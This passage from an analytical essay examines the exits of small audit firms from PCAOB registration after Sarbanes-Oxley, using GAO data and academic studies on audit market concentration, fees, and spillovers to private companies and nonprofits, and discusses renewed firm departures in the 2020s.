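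More frequent inspection would probably not have helped much in the United States. The PCAOB inspected BF Borgers four times in six years, more often than the law required for a firm with fewer than 100 clients. It skipped 2020, in the middle of the firm's fastest growth, but an inspection that year would most likely have produced one more bad report. The Board had no quick way to remove a firm after such reports, since it first had to bring and prove a disciplinary case. A private investigation may have been under way for some time. The Board disciplined two of the firm's former auditors, in 2019 and 2022, over audits dating back as far as 2014, but the firm itself kept signing opinions until the SEC stopped it.

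## Did the exits concentrate the audit market?

Several comment letters on the PCAOB's registration rules warned that the new regime might leave a few firms with even more of the audit market. Auditors with fewer rivals may charge more and may put less work into each audit. If that happened after more than 600 small firms left, it would offset some of whatever investors gained from losing weak auditors.

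The exits barely changed concentration in the national market. Small audit firms earned only a few percent of all audit fees, and companies that left one small auditor nearly always hired another small one. Concentration among the auditors of small companies fell over the same years because the Big Four were giving up small clients. But national figures don't measure whether a tiny company lost the only suitable auditor in its city, and most studies of competition and audit quality cover much larger companies.

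### Two markets

Large and small public companies mostly buy their audits from different firms. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the Big Four audited roughly 97 percent of public companies with sales between $250 million and $5 billion, and almost all of those with higher sales. The audit of a large multinational can take hundreds of staff, far more than most small audit firms have.

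The market for large audits became concentrated before PCAOB inspections began. Mergers in 1989 and 1998 reduced eight large firms to five, and Arthur Andersen's collapse left four. The top four firms audited companies that made 63 percent of all public company sales in 1988, 71 percent in 1997 and 99 percent in 2002.

The departure of hundreds of small auditors did not remove any firm that a large company would have hired. For its follow-up study, *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), GAO asked Fortune 1000 companies which firm they would hire if they had to change auditor. Eighty-six percent said they were unlikely to choose any of the four midsize firms ranked just below the Big Four, and none said it was likely to choose a smaller firm.

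The firms that left had audited much smaller companies. GAO examined all auditor changes between January 2003 and June 2007. Companies that moved from one small auditor to another had average revenue of about $6 million and paid about $53,000 for an audit. Those that moved from one Big Four firm to another had average revenue of $1.7 billion and paid about $2 million. In any measure based on fees, one of these large companies therefore counts the same as about 38 of the small ones.

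### How the concentration index treats small firms

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. US antitrust authorities at the time considered a market below 1,000 unconcentrated and one above 1,800 highly concentrated.

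The concentration index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives small firms almost no weight. In a simplified audit market, four firms each earn 24 percent of the fees and 600 small firms share the other 4 percent equally. The four large firms contribute 4 × 24² = 2,304 points. Each small firm has about 0.0067 percent of the market, and all 600 together contribute less than 0.03 of a point. The table shows how the index changes when small firms leave.

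| What happens | Share of each large firm | Small firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has left yet | 24% | 600 share 4% | 2,304.03 |
| Half the small firms leave and the other half take their clients | 24% | 300 share 4% | 2,304.05 |
| Half the small firms leave and the four large firms take their clients | 24.5% | 300 share 2% | 2,401 |
| All the small firms leave and the four large firms take their clients | 25% | None | 2,500 |
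| One small firm takes the clients of the other 599 | 24% | One has 4% | 2,320 |

The effect on concentration depends almost entirely on which firms take over the clients. Three hundred exits leave the concentration index unchanged if the clients move to other small firms, but raise it by 97 points if they move to the four large firms.

The last row shows that a national fee index can barely rise even when small companies lose their choice of auditor. In that row, a single firm does every small audit in the country, so a small company that the four large firms won't accept has only one firm it can hire. The national index rises by only 16 points, while an index for the small firms' part of the market alone would go from about 17 to the maximum of 10,000.

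For the same reason, a national index can fail to show a loss of choice in one city. If four small auditors each have a quarter of the small public companies in a city, the index for that market is 2,500. If two of them leave and the other two split the departing firms' clients evenly, it doubles to 5,000, while the national index moves by a tiny fraction of a point. Distance matters because audit staff have to visit the client, and a company that pays $53,000 for its audit has little money to cover their travel.

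When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. In 2006 Deloitte earned 21.2 percent of all audit fees and KPMG 19.4 percent, so a merger between them would have added 2 × 21.2 × 19.4, or about 823 points. GAO simulated this merger and got almost the same result. A merger between two firms with 0.01 percent each would add 0.0002 points.

### Concentration before and after the exits

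The real market in 2006 was much like the simplified one. PricewaterhouseCoopers had 30.3 percent of the fees and Ernst & Young had 23.5 percent. The squares of their shares and those of Deloitte and KPMG add up to 2,296, and GAO calculated an index of 2,300 for the whole market. The 434 other US firms that GAO identified as auditing at least one public company therefore had almost no effect on the index. More than half of them had only one to four such clients.

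GAO's 2003 study put its index of audit market concentration at 2,566 after Andersen's collapse. The 2008 study put the index at about 2,390 for 2002, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. In the 2008 study, the index fell by about 90 points between 2002 and 2006, when most of the small firms left.

Small firms' share of audit fees fell from 2.3 percent in 2002 to 1.9 percent in 2004. Section 404 took effect for larger companies in late 2004 and pushed up their fees, which would have reduced small firms' share even if the exits had sent no clients to larger auditors. By 2006 the small firms had 2.9 percent, more than before the exits.

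GAO also divided companies by revenue. The percentages below are shares of companies rather than of fees, and the midsize firms audited the remainder.

| Company's annual revenue | Big Four, 2002 | Big Four, 2006 | Small firms, 2002 | Small firms, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% | 45% | 69% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% | 5% | 13% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% | 3% | 2% |
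| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% | 1% | 0% |

The Big Four lost half their share of the smallest companies while hundreds of small auditors left. People at the largest firms told GAO they had been short of staff, so they resigned from some small clients and raised fees beyond what others would pay. GAO's concentration index for companies with revenue under $100 million fell from 1,400 to about 800, moving that part of the market from moderately concentrated to unconcentrated.

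Most companies that left a small auditor hired another small one. Of the 3,565 that left between January 2003 and June 2007, 3,348 (94 percent) did so, while 116 went to a midsize firm and 101 to the Big Four. These figures cover every change of auditor, including ordinary dismissals, so they don't isolate the clients of firms that quit, but at most 101 of those clients could have moved to the Big Four in that period.

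The 101 companies that moved from small auditors to the Big Four were bigger than the rest. They paid an average of about $431,000, or roughly $44 million in total. But 742 companies, which had been paying about $169 million in total, left the Big Four for small auditors. Measured by fees, small firms therefore gained almost four times as much business from the Big Four as they lost to them.

This does not mean that the smallest companies had more auditors to choose from, because even the index for companies with revenue under $100 million mostly reflects the Big Four. If small auditors split half of the fees in that part of the market equally, cutting their number from 1,000 to 400 raises the index by less than four points. GAO measured a fall of about 600 points, so the Big Four's withdrawal would have hidden any effect of the small auditors' exits.

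The small audit firms that remained also had more work. GAO's percentages imply that small firms audited about 2,500 of the smallest companies in 2006, up from about 1,600 in 2002, even though there were fewer such firms. Hermanson and colleagues found that growing firms were more likely to have deficient audits in the same period, so a less concentrated market was not necessarily better for investors.

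### Choice and fees

GAO's 2008 study surveyed companies, which gives better evidence of choice than any index. Among companies with a market value under $75 million, 34 percent would have had three or fewer auditors to choose from if they had to change, and more than 40 percent would have had at least six. About three quarters of these small companies thought they had enough choice. Among Fortune 1000 companies, about 80 percent had three or fewer alternatives, and more than half thought they had too few.

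The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about the exits. GAO surveyed companies that were still public in 2007, so it would have missed any company that left the market because it couldn't find an auditor. GAO's 2003 survey covered only the Fortune 1000, so there is no earlier figure for small companies, and the 34 percent may have been lower before the exits.

Audit fees rose most among small companies, where concentration was falling. Between 2000 and 2006, the median fee as a share of company assets rose by 334 percent for companies with revenue under $100 million and by 190 percent for those with revenue over $1 billion. Concentration as GAO measured it is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in small companies' fees.

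GAO used a statistical model to test whether companies paid higher audit fees in industries with more concentrated audit markets, starting with data on more than 12,000 companies. In general, they did not, though the largest companies paid about half a percent more where concentration was 10 percent above average. By comparison, companies that had completed a section 404 audit of their internal controls paid roughly 45 percent more than those that had not.

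GAO's model is a weak test for tiny companies. GAO measured concentration by industry nationwide, so the model could not show whether the last small auditor in a city charged a high fee. GAO also had to drop companies with incomplete financial data, and it noted that small companies were especially likely to have gaps.

Price competition can also produce a concentrated market. In its 2003 study, GAO simulated a market in which companies chose auditors on price alone. The Big Four audited 64 percent of the sampled companies in the simulation, close to their actual share of 62.2 percent. This similarity does not prove that the actual market was price-competitive.

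### From 2003 to 2023

The pattern GAO found lasted. Bourveau and colleagues followed the market from 2003 to 2023 and found that the Big Four kept a remarkably stable share of total audit fees but audited a much smaller proportion of the companies traded on Nasdaq and over the counter.

The Big Four's share of clients also appears to have fallen. In 2003, GAO put it at 78 percent of public companies. According to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, the Big Four now audit 49.7 percent of all SEC-registered companies, but 89.5 percent of "large accelerated filers", the SEC's category for the biggest. Some of the drop from 78 to 49.7 percent probably comes from which companies each source counted, but a decline is consistent with Bourveau and colleagues' findings.

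Ervine (2024), in *Public Company Auditors*, reports that 239 firms audited 6,607 SEC registrants in early 2024, and that the top ten audited 68 percent of them. The other 229 firms therefore shared about 2,100 clients, an average of roughly nine each.

A year later the top ten's share had fallen again, from 70 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four lose share of SEC audits*. Those figures leave out shell companies set up to buy other businesses. Ernst & Young had cut about 100 clients to narrow its list, and the closure of BF Borgers, which had ranked eighth, probably contributed too. If so, concentration fell partly because of a closure that left small companies with one fewer auditor to choose from.

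Many small and new companies use the bigger audit firms. PCAOB's *Who Audits Emerging Growth Companies?* uses filings from May 2022 to November 2023 to study a legal category of mostly young companies that get lighter disclosure rules. Firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, or their foreign affiliates, audited more than 1,000 of the 1,458 exchange-listed companies in this category and about half of the 1,141 unlisted ones. But annual inspection is a sign of a firm's size, not its quality, and by 2021 BF Borgers was big enough to be inspected every year.

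The number of audit firms registered with the PCAOB fell sharply after 2010, but most of those that deregistered had done very little auditing of public companies. Bourveau and colleagues conclude that these departures did not necessarily leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

This is reassuring about the fall in registrations, but less so about the first wave of exits, most of which the PCAOB's register doesn't record. Firms also often give up their public clients some time before they deregister. If a firm audited ten companies in 2005 but none in 2010, the year it deregistered, a researcher who checked only 2010 would count it as inactive.

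### Does weaker competition make audits worse?

Competition gives auditors a reason to do good work, because an unhappy client can leave. But management may be unhappy because the auditor is strict, and an auditor that is hard to replace can refuse to approve a doubtful figure with less fear of losing the business.

*Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Bleibtreu and Stefani, 2021) reviews the research and finds mixed evidence on whether concentration lowers audit quality. Bleibtreu and Stefani argue that a new rule can change both auditors' incentives and the number of auditors, and that each affects the other. For example, a ban on selling other services to audit clients removes a reason to please the client. It also cuts profits, so firms that can no longer cover their fixed costs leave. The remaining firms then have more clients, so each client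 matters less to them.

That last effect could have made the new auditors more independent than the departing firms they replaced. A company may have been its old auditor's only public client. At a firm that already has 40 other public clients of the same size, it would bring in about 2.4 percent of the fees from public companies, so the firm could afford to lose it.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) compared American cities and found that companies were more likely to restate their accounts where auditors faced more competition. Regulators had feared the opposite. One explanation is that a company in a competitive city can easily find a more lenient auditor.

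But restatements could be more common in competitive cities even if the original audits were no worse, because companies there may change auditors more often and new auditors find their predecessors' mistakes. Cities with many auditors may also have more young, fast-growing companies whose accounts are hard to get right. Like a national index, a city index based on fees mainly measures how large firms divide up large clients. Newton and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that concentration always harms audits, but it is weak evidence about how concentration affects a company with $6 million of revenue.

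**Lasting profits at the Big Four.** Ciconte and Kitto (2025), in *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, measured competition by whether high profits last. In a competitive market, an unusually profitable audit should attract rivals who offer a lower fee, and the extra profit should soon disappear. According to Going Concern, Ciconte and Kitto compared each audit's profitability with that of other audits in the same year, and then estimated how far one year's difference predicted the next:

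**abnormal profit this year = constant + b × abnormal profit last year + remainder**

If an audit earns ten percentage points more than average and b is 0.2, the advantage falls to two points after one year and 0.4 after two, ignoring the constant and the remainder. If b is 0.8, the advantage is still 6.4 points after two years, which suggests that rivals are not competing it away.

Ciconte and Kitto used confidential PCAOB data on all the Big Four's audits of SEC issuers from 2008 to 2016. They found that abnormal profits persisted, so the market was not perfectly competitive. Where profits persisted more, auditors spent fewer hours and audit quality was higher. They measured quality using restatements, inspection findings and discretionary accruals, so the result doesn't depend only on inspectors' judgments.

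In Ciconte's explanation, some auditors develop expertise that rivals can't easily copy, which lets them work faster, do better audits and keep the extra profit. If that is right, good auditing causes the lasting profits, and weak competition doesn't necessarily improve audits. Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about claiming cause and effect. The finding doesn't carry over to the small-firm market, where a sole practitioner who becomes the last auditor in town may have no special expertise.

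Inspection could also concentrate an audit market without any firms leaving, if companies prefer auditors that a regulator has checked. This is hard to test among American auditors of public companies because the PCAOB inspects them all, so Aobdia and Shroff studied other countries, where the PCAOB inspects only the firms that work on audits of SEC registrants. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share* summarises their results.

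The average inspected auditor gained between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points of market share compared with uninspected firms in the same country, a relative increase of 3.5 to 6.4 percent. Auditors whose reports contained substantial criticism gained no share. Estimated gains were 0.5 to 1.4 points in more corrupt countries, while estimates for less corrupt countries ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.4. This suggests that clients value inspection most in countries where they otherwise have the least reason to trust auditors.

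These firms were large in their own markets. If a gain of 0.4 percentage points was a 3.5 percent increase, their starting market share was about 11 percent, and the upper figures imply about 14 percent. So the study does not show that a small American firm would attract public clients by being inspected, especially when all its rivals are inspected too. It does give some support to the reasoning of partners who told Read and colleagues that they had registered, without any SEC clients, to impress private companies and nonprofits.

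*The Effect of Potential Entrants on Audit Market Competition* (Williams 2025) is the most relevant study for the first wave of exits because it covers the clients of auditors that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Williams used data on the offices of all US audit firms, including those without public clients, and counted two kinds of office as potential competitors: offices of firms that audit public companies only from other offices, and offices of firms that are registered with the PCAOB but audit no public companies.

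Potential competition of this kind was correlated with better audits and lower fees. A small auditor presumably takes more care and charges less if a nearby accountant could take over its client. But places with many accounting offices differ in other ways that could explain the correlation. For instance, they may have more trained staff to hire, which could improve audits and reduce fees even without the threat of competition.

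Newton's team and Williams appear to disagree about whether competition helps because they measured different things. A company has more chances to shop for a lenient opinion in a city with many auditors that already have public clients. An office that has never audited a public company may be less useful for opinion shopping, but it can still discourage the existing auditor from overcharging. Kitto and colleagues found that firms new to public company auditing did worse audits than others, so a small company might benefit from having potential entrants nearby but be badly served if it hired one.

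Williams's result also makes the fall in registrations harder to dismiss. Bourveau and colleagues judged departing firms by how many public companies they had audited, but Williams counts a registered firm with no public clients as a potential entrant. Its deregistration could therefore weaken competition even though no company loses its auditor. Similarly, in the first wave, a firm that gave up its last public client in 2005 but stayed registered could still have put some pressure on its neighbours' fees, while one that quit in 2003 without registering would have had to apply to the PCAOB before it could compete again.

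## Where did the departing firms go, and who bore the cost?

Most of the small firms that stopped auditing public companies probably stayed in business. Many had only one public client and could drop it without changing their practice much. Nobody appears to have traced all of the 600 or more firms that left, so the number that closed is unknown.

Private companies and nonprofits bore some of the cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the exits caused little of it. Nearly all the public companies that lost a small auditor found another. The cost of switching is much less clear, because there appears to be no study of the fees they paid afterwards.

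### Leaving public audits without closing

A firm with no public clients can go on auditing private companies, charities and local governments without PCAOB inspection. It still needs a state licence, and many states also require peer review.

After giving up its 40 public clients, Grassi concentrated on private clients, tax and consulting, according to *Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing*. Citrin Cooperman, a New York firm, stopped auditing public companies almost a year before the registration deadline. One of the firm's clients, the cheese maker Lucille Farms, disclosed the decision in an SEC filing, according to Accounting Today's *Citrin Cooperman Ditches Public Audits* (2002). Citrin Cooperman's managing partner said the firm had worried about "the integrity and reliability of the information that we were receiving" from public companies.

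### Private companies that borrow from banks

Public companies, private companies and nonprofits hire from much the same pool of accountants. Accountants who give up public clients have more time for the others. But when public companies suddenly need more work done, as they did when section 404 took effect in late 2004, accountants have less time for everyone else. Duguay and colleagues looked for both effects.

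For private companies, Duguay and colleagues used data from the Risk Management Association, a bankers' association that records what kind of accounts borrowers and loan applicants give to its member banks. The data cover about two million sets of accounts from 1995 to 2011. Of these, 54 percent were what Duguay and colleagues call "attested", meaning that an accountant had audited, reviewed or compiled them. In a review, the accountant questions management and analyses the figures but doesn't test them against evidence. In a compilation, the accountant only arranges the company's figures as financial statements and gives no assurance about them. The rest were mostly tax returns and accounts that companies had prepared themselves.

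Duguay and colleagues estimated roughly this equation:

**attested share = usual level for the industry, region and company size + long-run trend + effect of the years 2004 to 2009 + remainder**

Between 2003 and 2005, the attested share fell by 6.3 percentage points, or about 12 percent of its level before the Act. That drop somewhat overstates the shortage because the share was unusually high in 2003. From 2004 to 2009, the share averaged 2.2 points below its trend, a fall of about 4 percent. It was back on trend by 2010.

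Companies did not give up audits in measurable numbers, but reviews fell by 4.7 percent and compilations by 8.4 percent. Duguay and colleagues suggest that contracts, for example with banks, required companies to keep their audits, so these companies probably paid more. They had no data on private companies' fees to check this. Bankers told GAO that the Act had not changed what they required of private borrowers, and that for the smallest ones they often relied on credit scores and personal guarantees. A small borrower could therefore often manage without a compilation when accountants became scarce.

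The timing of companies' financial years supports the view that a shortage of accountants caused the fall. Most American companies end their financial year in December, so accountants are busiest in the months that follow. The fall was about 2.7 points smaller in the industries with the most companies ending their year at another time than in the industries with the fewest.

### Nonprofits and their audit fees

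Nonprofits that spent at least $500,000 a year in federal grants could not skip the audit, because the law required one. They also disclosed their accounting fees and the name of their auditor. Duguay and colleagues could therefore study prices for this group, using data on 8,123 nonprofits between 2000 and 2009.

They compared nonprofits whose auditors took on section 404 work for public companies with nonprofits whose auditors did not:

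**extra fee rise = change in fees where the auditor took on section 404 work − change in fees where it did not**

The subtraction removes anything that raised fees for both groups, such as inflation. A single bad year can't explain the result either, because auditors began section 404 audits in different years. Of the 138 that did these audits and had nonprofit clients, 57 began in 2004 and the others later. Fees in the two groups moved together until the auditor's first section 404 audit.

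After that, fees rose by an extra 5.4 percent at nonprofits that kept the same auditor, or roughly $5,300 a year on that group's average fee of about $98,000. Other versions of the test gave estimates between 4.2 and 6.5 percent. When a nonprofit's auditor took on section 404 work, the nonprofit also became 6.7 percentage points more likely to change auditor, an increase that more than doubled the usual rate.

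PCAOB inspection could also explain the fee increase, because inspected firms may have started doing more thorough audits for all their clients and charging accordingly. But that should have raised fees by similar amounts whatever month a nonprofit's year ended, and the extra rise was about 11.5 percent for December year-ends and 3.8 percent for others. The gap had mostly closed by 2009, as more accountants entered the profession. According to MIT Sloan (2017), study co-author Sutherland said there were enough auditors again.

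The 5.4 percent may understate the full effect of section 404. Auditors in the comparison group probably lost some staff to the busier firms, which would have raised their fees too.

### A lasting split between public and nonprofit auditors

Although the shortage ended, nonprofits did not return to their old auditors. Duguay and colleagues used data from 2000 to estimate how likely a nonprofit was to hire a firm with at least 100 public clients, given its size, state and type of activity. The predictions were accurate until 2004 but much too high after that. For 2013, the model predicted that these firms would have 16.4 percent of the nonprofit market, but their actual share was 6.1 percent.

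Firms that kept both public company and nonprofit clients increasingly served them from different offices. The concentration index for nonprofit audits more than halved between 2003 and 2009 and stayed low through 2013, while the index for public company audits did not fall similarly. From 2003 to 2013, the number of auditors with at least five nonprofit clients in the data grew by 26 percent, from 54 to 68.

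Duguay and colleagues attribute the temporary effects (fewer attested accounts, higher fees and more changes of auditor) to the demand for labour that section 404 created. They attribute the lasting split mainly to the separate regime for public company audits, which gave firms a reason to specialise.

The second explanation is less certain than the first. Full inspections and section 404 both began in 2004, so the timing doesn't separate their effects. Section 404 could have caused some of the split by itself, because auditors can test a company's internal controls at any time of year, which gave them work in the quiet months when they used to audit nonprofits. Duguay and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully identify why the split occurred. Audit partners told them that nonprofits were less profitable because firms billed them at lower hourly rates.

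### How much came from the exits

The best evidence on the effect of the exits themselves comes from 2002 and 2003, when many small firms had left but section 404 had not yet taken effect. In those years, the share of private borrowers with attested financial statements was 1.4 percentage points higher than expected. Duguay and colleagues had predicted an increase because firms that gave up public clients would have more time for private ones. They found no similar effect among nonprofits, and suggest that the departing accountants specialised in for-profit businesses.

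So if the exits affected private companies at all, they probably helped slightly. Even that is uncertain, because the bankers' data don't identify the accountants, and the extra reports may have come from firms that had never audited a public company. Banks may also have asked for more accountants' reports after the Enron scandal, although the bankers who spoke to GAO did not remember any change.

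The rise in nonprofits' fees is hard to attribute to the exits, because it occurred at clients of firms that stayed in public company auditing and took on section 404 work. A firm that left in 2003 never did section 404 work, so its nonprofit clients would be in the comparison group, where fees rose less. The lasting split mostly concerns firms too large to be among those that left. Even if all 14 additional nonprofit auditors had left public company auditing, they would be only about 2 percent of the firms that did, though the count omits firms with fewer than five nonprofit clients.

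### The public companies they left behind

A public company needs an audit opinion to file its annual accounts, so losing its auditor can be serious. GAO found that 1,597 companies left a small auditor in 2003 and 2004. By December 2004, 61 of them (3.8 percent) had reported no new auditor, compared with 4.4 percent of companies that left a large auditor. GAO concluded that other firms had effectively absorbed the clients of small firms that merged or did not register.

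Those figures include companies that dismissed their auditor, many of which presumably had a replacement in mind. Companies whose auditor resigned are more comparable to those whose auditor left public company auditing. Udeh's *Auditor Changes in the SOX Era* counted how many companies had no successor auditor after a resignation.

| Year | Resignations by firms outside the Big Four | No successor | Resignations by the Big Four | No successor |
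|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 348 | 40 (11.5%) | 164 | 22 (13.4%) |
| 2004 | 420 | 22 (5.2%) | 261 | 14 (5.4%) |
| 2005 | 460 | 24 (5.2%) | 226 | 6 (2.7%) |
| 2006 | 449 | 20 (4.5%) | 137 | 5 (3.6%) |
| 2007 | 442 | 18 (4.1%) | 101 | 3 (3.0%) |

The rate was high in 2003, the year of the registration deadline, which suggests that the exits may have left some companies without an auditor. But it was just as high among companies dropped by the Big Four, which were not leaving the market, so a general reluctance to accept risky clients after Enron would better explain both figures. The rate for firms outside the Big Four also rose to 9.2 percent in 2008, during the recession, and was 10.5 percent in 2012. Udeh's data start in 2003, so they can't show what rate was normal before the Act.

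Neither GAO nor Udeh measured how long companies went without an auditor, so a company that searched for six months and one that found a new firm within a week may both count as having a successor auditor.

There appears to be no published estimate of the audit fees that companies paid after their small auditor left the market. Audit fees rose for small companies in general, including those that kept their auditor. The exits could have raised or lowered fees, since a new auditor with fewer rivals could charge more, but Udeh mentions that companies may get a discount in a new auditor's first year. Public companies disclose their audit fees, so a researcher could compare companies whose small auditor left with similar ones whose small auditor stayed.

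Some companies that changed firms probably had little disruption. DynTek, a networking and software consulting company, followed the partners who handled its audit from Grassi to Marcum & Kliegman in 2003, according to Accounting Today, so it kept auditors who already knew its business.

**Leaving the public market.** It is also unknown how many companies stopped being public because they had lost their auditor. GAO found that the share of companies going private that cited the direct costs of being public, which include audit fees, rose from 32 percent in 2001 to 58 percent in 2003. But GAO had no separate category for losing an auditor, and about a third of the companies in 2003 gave no reason. It also counted only companies that voluntarily ended their SEC registration, which leaves out any that couldn't find an auditor and stopped filing without deregistering.

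DeFond and Lennox's going-concern result, which is evidence that the exits helped investors, also leaves out companies that never found a new auditor. Those companies have no new opinion to compare with the old one, so the result doesn't include the harm to their shareholders.

### Weak auditors with private clients

The main measures of audit quality, including restatements, going-concern opinions and PCAOB inspection results, cover public companies. They can improve when a weak auditor moves to private clients, even if its audits are no better than before.

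Suppose that weak firms do 100 of 1,000 public company audits. Forty percent of their audits are poor, compared with 20 percent at other firms, so there are 220 poor public company audits. The weak firms then swap these clients for 100 private clients of the better firms. The number of poor public company audits falls to 200, but the number of poor private audits rises by 20. Auditing as a whole is no better, although every statistic about public companies has improved. (The figures are invented.)

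Nobody knows how much of this happened. Large public company auditors gave up some nonprofit clients, but Duguay and colleagues did not report whether the departing small firms took that work. Many leavers already worked mainly for private clients, so the shift may have been small. If weak firms did take on more private work, few people could have noticed, because peer review was the main outside check on it, and DeFond and Lennox found that the leavers had been more likely to avoid peer review than the firms that stayed.

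A poor audit may do less harm at a private company, because a bank can ask the borrower for more information or demand collateral, while a small shareholder in a public company can't. Donors to a charity are more like the small shareholder.

Nonprofits that spend large federal grants have public audit reports that name the auditor, so a researcher should be able to check whether the firms that left public company auditing from 2002 to 2004 took on more of these audits. Firms that moved to auditing private companies would be much harder to trace, because most private companies do not publish their accounts.

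## Why are firms leaving again in the 2020s?

The number of audit firms registered with the PCAOB fell by roughly 21 percent between 2021 and 2025. Most registered firms do no work that requires registration, so they can leave without any company losing its auditor. But some firms that did such work have also left, including two large, established ones, CliftonLarsonAllen and Armanino.

Critics blame the cost and risk of the Board's rules for the departures. Their main example is QC 1000, a quality control standard that would originally have applied even to firms with no public clients. The Board dropped that requirement in September 2026 and now plans to change how it inspects firms.

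### Idle registrations and working auditors

Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants gives the 21 percent figure in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026). Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, estimated in a speech in early 2025 that the number of registered US firms had fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2021. If Henry's figure also covers foreign firms, about 1,830 firms were registered in 2021, and the number has since fallen by almost 400.

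Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that most firms still registered with the PCAOB at the end of 2025 were not auditing issuers or securities brokers or dealers, or playing a substantial role in issuer audits signed by another firm.

| | US firms | Non-US firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 646 | 798 | 1,444 |
| Did none of this work | 340 (53%) | 523 (66%) | 863 (60%) |
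| Did some of it | 306 | 275 | 581 |

Of the 306 working US firms, 112 audited only brokers and dealers. That leaves at most 194 that audited a public company, and 87 of those had one to five such clients. GAO identified 438 US firms with at least one public client in 2006, so the number of such firms has probably more than halved since then. This drop is larger than the recent fall in registrations, but it is unclear how much of it happened after 2021. Bourveau and colleagues found that most firms that deregistered up to 2023 had done very little public company auditing.

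Of the firms that withdrew from registration in 2025, 58 percent told the PCAOB that they did no work requiring it, 12 percent cited a merger or the firm's dissolution, and only 7 percent cited increased regulation. Another 20 percent gave no reason.

The 7 percent probably understates the effect of regulation. A firm that gave up its last public client in 2022 to avoid another inspection could truthfully say in 2025 that it did no work requiring registration. An idle firm might also have withdrawn its registration because a new rule was about to make staying registered more expensive.

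### The 97 notices of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the Board announced that it had issued a "Notice of Delinquency and Impending Withdrawal" to 97 registered firms (PCAOB, *All Auditor Updates*, 2026). The notice is a warning, and a firm that receives one can still keep its registration. The trade press article *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) nevertheless called the notices the largest mass revocation in the Board's history.

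The notice is part of a procedure under Rule 2107(h), which the SEC approved in January 2025. If a firm neither files its annual report nor pays its annual fee for two consecutive years, the Board may treat this as a request to withdraw. The fee is $500 for most firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB revises deregistration rule* (2024). The first two years that counted were 2025 and 2026, so the Board could not use the rule before autumn 2026.

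A firm has 60 days to respond to the notice. If the Board sent all 97 notices on the day of the announcement, the firms have until early January 2027. Previously, as the SEC explained, the Board could remove a firm only if the firm asked to leave or the Board revoked its registration as punishment. A firm that loses its registration under the new procedure may apply again.

Very likely, few or none of the 97 firms audited issuers, though the announcement gives no figure. In August 2024, 80 of the 1,544 registered firms had missed both the report and the fee for two years. Gary Gensler, then SEC chairman, noted that none of those 80 had issued an audit report for a public company since the start of 2021, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Approves New PCAOB Procedure That Revokes Delinquent Firms' Registrations*. A firm that earns tens of thousands of dollars from a public client also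 has little reason to risk that income over $500.

If all 97 firms lose their registration, the number of registered firms will fall by almost 7 percent, slightly more than it did in 2025, though perhaps no company will have to find a new auditor. The decline would mostly reflect a cleanup of the register, so it would be a misleading measure of change in the audit market.

The Board had a reason to remove such firms even if they audited nobody. Gensler argued that they should not be able to market themselves as PCAOB-registered, as some firms without SEC clients had hoped to do in 2003. A bank or charity may not realise that the PCAOB has never inspected such a firm. In February 2024 the Board also proposed to ban misleading statements about registration, but it deferred that rule when it adopted Rule 2107(h).

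### How the leavers differ from those of 2002 to 2004

The 600 or more firms in DeFond and Lennox's study had all audited public companies, but most of the firms that left the register in the 2020s had not audited one recently, if ever. The two totals therefore can't show which period was worse for companies looking for an auditor.

Firms that give up their public clients now also know much more about inspection than those that left in 2003. They have usually been through several inspections, so their decisions are better evidence of how burdensome oversight is.

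Inspection histories would also allow a better test of whether the firms that leave are worse auditors. A researcher could compare firms with the same number of public clients and ask whether those with more audit deficiencies were more likely to leave. DeFond and Lennox could not do this for firms that quit before the first inspections. No such study of the 2020s appears to exist yet, so it is too early to assume that the firms that left recently were weak auditors, or that they were good ones driven out by paperwork.

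### Why a large firm might leave

Fixed costs could explain why CliftonLarsonAllen and Armanino left, even though both were much larger than the typical firm that left in 2003. A firm spreads the cost of complying with PCAOB rules over its public clients only, so one with thousands of staff and a handful of public clients faces much the same cost per public client as a small practice. The larger firm can afford the cost more easily, but it has no more reason to bear it if the work loses money. It also has more private-company business to lose if a disciplinary case damages its reputation.

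Enforcement became tougher. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 134 cases over audit work under Erica Williams, who chaired the Board from the start of 2022 until July 2025. Sixty-six were against foreign firms. The other 68 amount to about 19 a year. If each case had involved a different firm, roughly 6 percent of today's 306 working US firms would have faced one each year.

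Ho objected to the kinds of penalties as well as their number. She criticised settlements that, from late 2022, barred individual auditors from having their firm or an insurer pay the fine. She also criticised a $250,000 penalty for KPMG's Israeli affiliate over filing errors that the firm had found and corrected itself. Such penalties raise the risk for careful firms as well as careless ones, so they do less to drive out weak auditors in particular.

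If fear of fines was the main cause, departures should slow down, because enforcement fell after Williams left. In 2025 the Board finalised 28 audit cases before she left and only five in the rest of the year. It imposed more than 98 percent of that year's $17.6 million in fines under her leadership. But departures may continue, because firms may take years to wind down their public work and may expect a future Board to be strict again.

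An auditor can also lose its public clients because there are fewer small public companies. Ho cites a report in which an SEC office counted 2,630 small public companies, almost half the total, and found that small companies accounted for most of the decline in exchange listings. The office named regulatory costs as one of the largest apparent contributors to that decline. If that is right, regulation may be reducing the number of auditors partly by reducing the number of companies that need one.

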